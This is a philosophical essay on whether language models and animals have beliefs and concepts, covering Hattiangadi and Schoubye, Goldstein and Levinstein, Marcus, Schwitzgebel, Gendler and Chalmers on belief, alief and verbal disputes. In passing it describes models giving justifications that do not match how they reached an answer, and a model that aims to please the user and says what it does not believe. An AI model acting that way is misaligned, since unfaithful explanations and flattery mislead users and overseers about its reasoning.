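1. A sentence means something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
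3. So what they output is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether the speaker is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on her intentions. She need not think about them in words. They may be *implicit*, by which Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean that the intentions encode information nonconceptually and show in what she does.

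The second premise matters more for belief, and they give several reasons for it. The list of numbers for "bat" is the same whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The same kind of program can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in the program indicates which of these its numbers encode. A language model is trained only to predict the next token. So if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical relations between tokens.

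The first of these reasons is true only at the start of the process. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates the list for a word with information from its context, so by the later layers the list for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The point about fish would also count against brains, because nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike too, and nothing in a single impulse shows which organ it came from. And if Herrmann and Levinstein are right, training a model to predict tokens doesn't determine which states it develops to do so.

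Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So nothing inside the model makes its states about Paris rather than whatever "Paris" means in that community.

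Dretske could accept this, because for him content depends on a system's history as well as its internal state. The two models would have different histories, since facts about Paris helped produce only one model's training texts. But Dretske also requires that the probability be 1, and the texts a model learns from contain mistakes. By that standard, the model carries the information that many texts call Paris the capital of France, but not that Paris is the capital. On a weaker notion of information, it could carry both.

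People also learn most of what they know about distant capitals from what others say, so a standard that rules out the model may also rule out much human knowledge. But people can often check a report in some other way, and a model that has processed only text cannot. Many current models also process images, and some control robots.

Even if language models' outputs were meaningless, the models might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud. Whether she means anything by them is debatable, but she certainly has beliefs.

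### Learning concepts from text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models can acquire concepts from text, at least until someone explains how. Whether they are right depends on what having a concept requires. A model could be trained on a great deal of text about red things without ever having processed an image.

A language model can't sort discs by colour, as a photocell can, so by that test the photocell has a better claim to the concept of red. But the model can do something similar with numbers. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had only processed text, a few examples that matched colour words with codes for amounts of red, green and blue light. Even when all the examples were shades of red, the model could work out which codes went with shades of blue. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that its states mirror the relations between colours. A person blind since birth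 may also know that red is closer to orange than to blue.

On Peacocke's conditions, a model lacks the concept of red unless it has visual experience, and adding a camera would not obviously give it that experience. The concept of *and* needs no such experience, and a model can make the right inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern. The model has the concept of *and* only if the states it joins already have contents, such as that the cup is red. So a model can't acquire its first concepts by making these inferences.

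A model's ability to write "The ball is red" after "The cup is red" is weak evidence that it meets the Generality Constraint, since it could treat each sentence separately. We need to know whether the same internal state represents red in both. Researchers who traced the activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the same components were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate components produced the words of each language. Crane's argument about inference requires reusable parts of this kind. However, models that have learned from text that A is B have often failed to answer that B is A.

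Giving reasons, the hardest test for a pigeon, is the easiest for a language model. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a model can defend the claim that something is red. But it is easy to produce plausible justifications that don't match how a model reached its answer, so the reasons it gives may not explain that answer.

A text-only model therefore does best on the accounts of concepts that are hardest for animals to satisfy, and worst on those that tie concepts to perception. Someone who denies that pigeons have beliefs because they can't give reasons should find it hard to dismiss language models by saying they have no concepts.

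### The model and the characters it voices

If a user asks a model to play a medieval monk, it may output "The Sun goes round the Earth". This doesn't show that the model believes it, just as an actor's lines don't show what the actor believes. Without such a request, it can be hard to tell whether an answer expresses the model's own belief or that of a character, such as a helpful assistant who agrees with the user. The coherence condition can't settle this, because a character's opinions may be as coherent as anyone's.

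Stories provide a simpler version of the problem, because a model has to keep what a character believes separate from what is true in the story. Experiments on models of three designs found that the internal state that holds the answer does not mark it as one or the other. Altering that state changed answers about what was real as much as answers about what a character believed. Separate parts of the model's activity determined which kind of question it was answering. If models generally work this way, finding the state that holds a piece of information won't tell us whether the model takes the information to be true, and we also have to find out how the model uses it.

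The believer could be the model with its fixed weights, a character, or one *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of a particular conversation. To compare models with instances, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from one instance still helped to predict answers from another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers from the same instance. So instances of a model seem to share standing information, from which each may reach its own view.

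Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations on all the leading theories of representation they consider, but that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. A small change of wording can change a model's behaviour, and they consider this potentially the most serious threat to belief in models. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, an instance that plays chess tries to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Another reply is that a model has one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Both replies could explain away almost any inconsistency, so they need tests that could prove them wrong. If the first is right, behaviour should be stable within a conversation, but Sokol and colleagues found that it sometimes was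 not.

Writing software gives better evidence of a model's dispositions to act than answering questions does. Models that write software break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that they act on what they take the code to contain and what they are trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, partly because users set these goals and many agents start each session without memories of the last. Neither is a strong reason to deny belief. A soldier who follows orders still has beliefs about where the enemy is, and a patient who will forget a conversation by tomorrow still has beliefs during it.

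The case for belief is therefore strongest where a model uses one piece of information to guide many different steps towards a goal and revises it when the evidence changes. Suppose a model reads in a file that a function returns a date, writes code that relies on this, sees a test fail because the function returns text, and corrects every place that depended on the mistake. This resembles the behaviour of the chimpanzee that gives up on a rattling box after seeing a stone. Someone could still deny that the model believed anything about the function on the grounds that belief requires consciousness, a requirement that Schwitzgebel's "belief*" leaves out.

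## Whether belief is one kind of state or several

One person may say that only conscious things have beliefs, and another that anything that can use and revise information has them. Both could be right if they mean different things by "belief". Marcus argues in *‘Belief’ and Belief* that the word has several senses and refers to one state in an adult human and another in a dog.

### Two senses of "believe"

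Jana shoots a man and tells the prosecutor that she only meant to scare him, because she believed the gun was empty. The prosecutor asks why, if she merely believed this, she didn't check. She answers that she saw no need, because she thought she had just examined the gun carefully, but she had actually examined a different one.

Marcus uses this exchange to distinguish two senses:

- In the *knowledge-minus* sense, which Marcus takes from Williamson, people believe something if, for all they know, they know it. Jana had no doubt that the gun was empty. We say that she "believed" it because she was wrong and so did not know it.
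- In the *weak* sense, people believe something if they rely on it while thinking that they don't know it. The prosecutor took Jana to mean this.

Marcus compares "belief" to "healthy", which applies to people and to food in different but related senses. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue instead that belief is always weak, meaning that it requires little evidence. They point out that "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" does not.

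The exchange doesn't quite prove that "believe" has two senses. If a man says his cousin is coming to stay, and a colleague asks what *he* does for a living, the man may have to explain that his cousin is a woman. He has to explain because "cousin" leaves the person's sex open, not because the word has a male sense and a female sense. Jana's "believed" may likewise have left open how sure she was.

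However we define "belief", being sure and being unsure explain behaviour differently. Marcus imagines Tweedledee and Tweedledum, who both want to see the view from a cliff but stay back from the edge. Tweedledee is sure that the fence will hold but has an irrational fear of falling. Tweedledum stays back because he isn't sure the fence will hold. Marcus thinks only a rational creature can be unsure in the way Tweedledum is, since this requires being aware that one's evidence is weak.

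People do say things like "Fido believes his bone is in the neighbour's garden, but he's not sure", perhaps to explain why he won't face the neighbour's rottweiler. Marcus replies that we can't tell whether a dog's reluctance comes from weak belief or from fear. But we could let Fido watch someone bury the bone in the garden, with the rottweiler still there. If he then went in, low confidence had probably been holding him back. Marcus can still say that having little confidence is not the same as being aware that one's evidence is weak. That seems right, and it is a difference between Fido and Tweedledum.

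### Does reason change the whole mind?

More broadly, Marcus claims that reason makes an animal's mind a different kind of mind, rather than simply adding abilities to it. He calls this the *Transformative Theory of Rationality*. He accepts that in both humans and animals, something has gone wrong if a belief is false or the believer does not act as if it were true. But adult humans, unlike dogs, understand these standards and can apply them in deciding what to believe. For Marcus, a person who believes something must grasp what they believe, understand that they have to accept what follows from it and reject what is incompatible with it, and be able to say that they believe it.

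Someone could accept all this and still say that humans have the same kind of state as dogs, plus the ability to examine it. Marcus argues against this by starting with weak belief. People who believe something weakly can express it as "This is so, but I may be wrong". If we take away the doubt, "This is so" remains, which they can express just as easily. Marcus concludes that all human belief involves the abilities people use to put their beliefs into words.

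The argument shows this at most for beliefs that people can doubt in words, and people may have beliefs that they can't doubt in this way. Schwitzgebel mentions a driver who knows when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but can't put this knowledge into words. Marcus could deny that she has a belief about this, but he would need a reason other than her inability to express it.

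Marcus also compares a dog's belief to the tail of a toy rat. Even if someone glued a real rat's tail to the toy, it would not have a tail in the sense that a rat does, because a tail in that sense must be a working organ of a living animal. Similarly, he argues, no similarity between human and canine brain processes could show that dogs have the kind of belief humans have.

### Doing the same job

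The comparison with the tail also helps Marcus's opponents, because the glued-on tail has no function for the toy, while a dog's belief is very useful to the dog. Starzak and Newen's test for belief in animals is whether one piece of information can serve different purposes, and human beliefs pass it too. Newen's example, quoted on Ruhr University Bochum's news site, is an animal that can use the information that food is available either to eat the food or to hide it. If a belief is any state that plays this role, people and some animals have the same kind of state.

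An argument in Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* supports this reply. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan says, does and feels the same things about them but has a very different internal structure, so we decide to say that Jordan "schmelieves" that they are hideous. We would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it for new acquaintances whose internal structure we didn't know. That word would be more useful than the other two. Schwitzgebel suggests that this shared state is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

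But a person and a dog share only some of the relevant dispositions, whereas Trina and Jordan share all of them. The dog goes to the door when it expects its owner, but it can't tell anyone why or wonder whether it has made a mistake. So the argument supports using one word for both only when we are interested in what they share.

Marcus allows that human and animal belief may be two species of one genus, but thinks the species explain the genus, not the other way round. It seems useful both to group the two together and to distinguish them. Features that people share with dogs explain why both go to the door, but someone can talk a person out of going because of something special about people.

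### Neither believing nor failing to believe

People don't always act in line with what they say they believe. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw her claim if she thought of this word, but she usually doesn't. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but it is better not to if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Spanish.

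Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does, but when he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes and denies it himself, she can tell he is lying. When she is at work and not thinking about him, does she believe that he smokes it?

Schwitzgebel answers that she is *in between* believing it and not believing it. This is different from being 60% confident, because she is quite sure of one thing at lunch and quite sure of the opposite at night. On his dispositional account, once we have described how she tends to act, think and feel in each situation, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it.

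Someone who thinks beliefs are representations stored in the brain will disagree. For them, there could still be a fact about whether Geraldine has stored the information that her son smokes marijuana, and in what form. They may be right, but even if we found such a representation, we would not know how to describe her unless we also knew what it did. If it affected her only at two in the morning, for example, she would still be in between believing and not believing that he smokes marijuana.

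Schwitzgebel treats conscious experiences such as surprise as part of ordinary believing, so he thinks a system without conscious experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He introduces *belief\** for cases where we want to set consciousness aside. A system believes\* something if it has the right dispositions to behave and to enter other states that we can also define by behaviour.

A robot in a nursing home goes to the drawer where it left the pills, though someone has since moved them. It tells people that the pills are there, and when it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether someone has moved them and starts to search. The robot believes\* that the pills are in the drawer. For a language model, the corresponding dispositions are mostly to output the claim consistently, draw obvious conclusions from it and give it up only in response to evidence. Schwitzgebel expects people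 to drop the asterisk, so the meaning of "belief" will gradually change. Two people could then agree that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer and still disagree about whether it feels anything when it finds the drawer empty.

### Trembling on safe glass

In 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, with a drop of thousands of feet beneath it. A reporter saw one woman clinging to the glass side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that visitors believe the walkway is safe, because nobody with even a slight doubt would step onto it. But they also have what she calls an *alief*, whose content is roughly that they are very high up, that this is dangerous and that they should get off.

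Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, so that they tend to occur together. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets it off, whether or not the person is aware of it. Unlike a belief, it can prompt action without a desire. Gendler thinks animals have aliefs too.

She argues that forgetting can't explain all such cases. She once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet with her, she began looking for it in her bag so she could put the cash in it. Doubt doesn't explain these cases either, since people don't leave a horror film thinking it was lucky that the monster stayed on the screen.

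Gendler's best example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. Volunteers watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup containing sugar from the second bottle. They did not believe that the bottle contained cyanide, and the label did not even invite them to imagine that it did. She attributes their reaction to the word "cyanide" alone.

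She infers that these reactions, like the trembling of the man in the cage, aren't beliefs, because evidence does not revise them. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that the states behind what people sincerely say are not fully sensitive to evidence either. For example, Rich sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and nothing he is told about the industry's cruelty changes his mind, though a visit to a slaughterhouse would. A baseball fielder uses the ball's flight to run to the right place, but he can't use it to say where the ball will land.

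The fielder's case is a good reason not to tie belief too closely to speech. The trembling visitor's case is a weaker reason, because nothing she learns about the glass stops her trembling. Practice might stop it, but Gendler would say that practice changes habits rather than beliefs.

### How many new kinds?

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, distinguishes three ways of explaining conflicts of this kind. The person may irrationally believe two contradictory things, different parts of a divided mind may have different beliefs, or one of the conflicting states may not be a belief at all. Gendler chooses the last explanation. A divided mind might better explain Geraldine's case if her reactions are consistent within each situation, but it explains less if she is frightened for her son in the same moment that she sincerely defends him.

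Thompson warns that the reasons for adding alief would justify adding many more states. He cites experiments that suggest infants expect people to act on false beliefs. Aliefs don't seem able to explain this expectation, since according to Gendler they are insensitive to the possibility that appearances misrepresent reality. We might then add "celiefs" for infants, "deliefs" for people with delusions, and so on. The features that are supposed to set alief apart, such as being automatic or insensitive to evidence, also come in degrees and are shared by other states.

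Thompson therefore asks anyone who proposes a new kind of state to distinguish it from recognised states, show why the closest of them is inadequate, and say what we gain by adding it. In his view, alief fails this test because beliefs that people hold without putting them into words, together with subdoxastic states, can explain what alief is meant to explain.

I find this more convincing as a demand than as a verdict on alief. A subdoxastic state is normally inaccessible to consciousness, but the visitor is well aware of her fear. An unspoken belief that she is in danger fits badly with her stepping onto the glass. A simpler possibility is that the walkway frightens her because it *looks* dangerous, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone measures them. But this would not explain the case of the sugar bottle, which did not look dangerous. Albahari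 (2014) accepts that alief is real but thinks it explains fewer cases than Gendler supposes, which seems about right.

### Doing without the word

A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does he go round the squirrel? William James answered that people have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "go round". The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

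Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* gives a general test for whether a dispute is only about a word. We ban the word and its synonyms, then ask whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of their original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word. To apply the test to belief, we can list the information a system holds, the inferences it makes, how it responds to evidence and what it does, and then see whether the parties still disagree about anything.

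Chalmers allows an exception for words that express very basic concepts. If we banned the only moral word in a language, its speakers could no longer state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would still be real. Someone might argue that "belief" is also such a word, but they would then have to explain what more there is to belief than a system's inferences, actions and experiences.

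Take Juliet, the professor who says that student athletes are as capable as her other students but treats them as less intelligent. (In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a similar Juliet holds that all races are equally intelligent.) Suppose that both parties agree on the following:

- She has good evidence that the athletes are as capable as the others.
- She concludes that a colleague who marks them down is being unfair, but not that the athlete in the front row probably has something useful to say.
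- A new study could change what she says about athletes, but would hardly affect her surprise when one of them makes a good point.
- She votes against a rule that would keep athletes off her course, but rarely calls on them in class.

A woman sincerely judges that athletes are as capable as anyone but often fails to treat them that way. One party says that she believes they are equally capable, and the other says that she doesn't fully believe it. Both can accept the first description, which doesn't use the word "believe". They may still disagree about whether she has one stored view that habit interferes with or two that conflict, which is a question for psychologists. If they agree about that too, they disagree only about how to use the word "believe".

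The choice of how to use the word "belief" can still matter, as it does when people argue about what counts as torture. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) prefers a demanding use, on which people must also live by what they endorse, because it directs attention to what matters most. If we say that Juliet believes in the athletes' ability, she may think she has nothing to correct. This is a reason to prefer the demanding use, but it doesn't add to what we know about Juliet.

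In Malcolm's example, a dog barks up an oak after the cat has climbed a maple. Two people may disagree about why it barks there, one thinking that it is only a habit and the other that the dog expects to find the cat in the oak. Their dispute isn't merely verbal, because changing what the dog wants would help to show which of them is right.

If experiments support the second view, and the dog runs to the maple as soon as it hears the cat there, Davidson would still deny that the dog had believed the cat was in the oak, because it doesn't recognize that it was wrong. His opponent could agree, and say that the dog simply stopped expecting the cat to be in the oak. They would then seem to disagree only about the word "belief", much as Stich suspected. Marcus could insist that the dog's state differs in kind from ours, but unless he expects the dog to do or experience something his opponent doesn't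 expect, this is a disagreement about how to classify states.

But they might disagree about whether the dog feels surprised when it hears the cat in the maple. Neither the four items on the list nor any decision about how to use the word "belief" would settle this.
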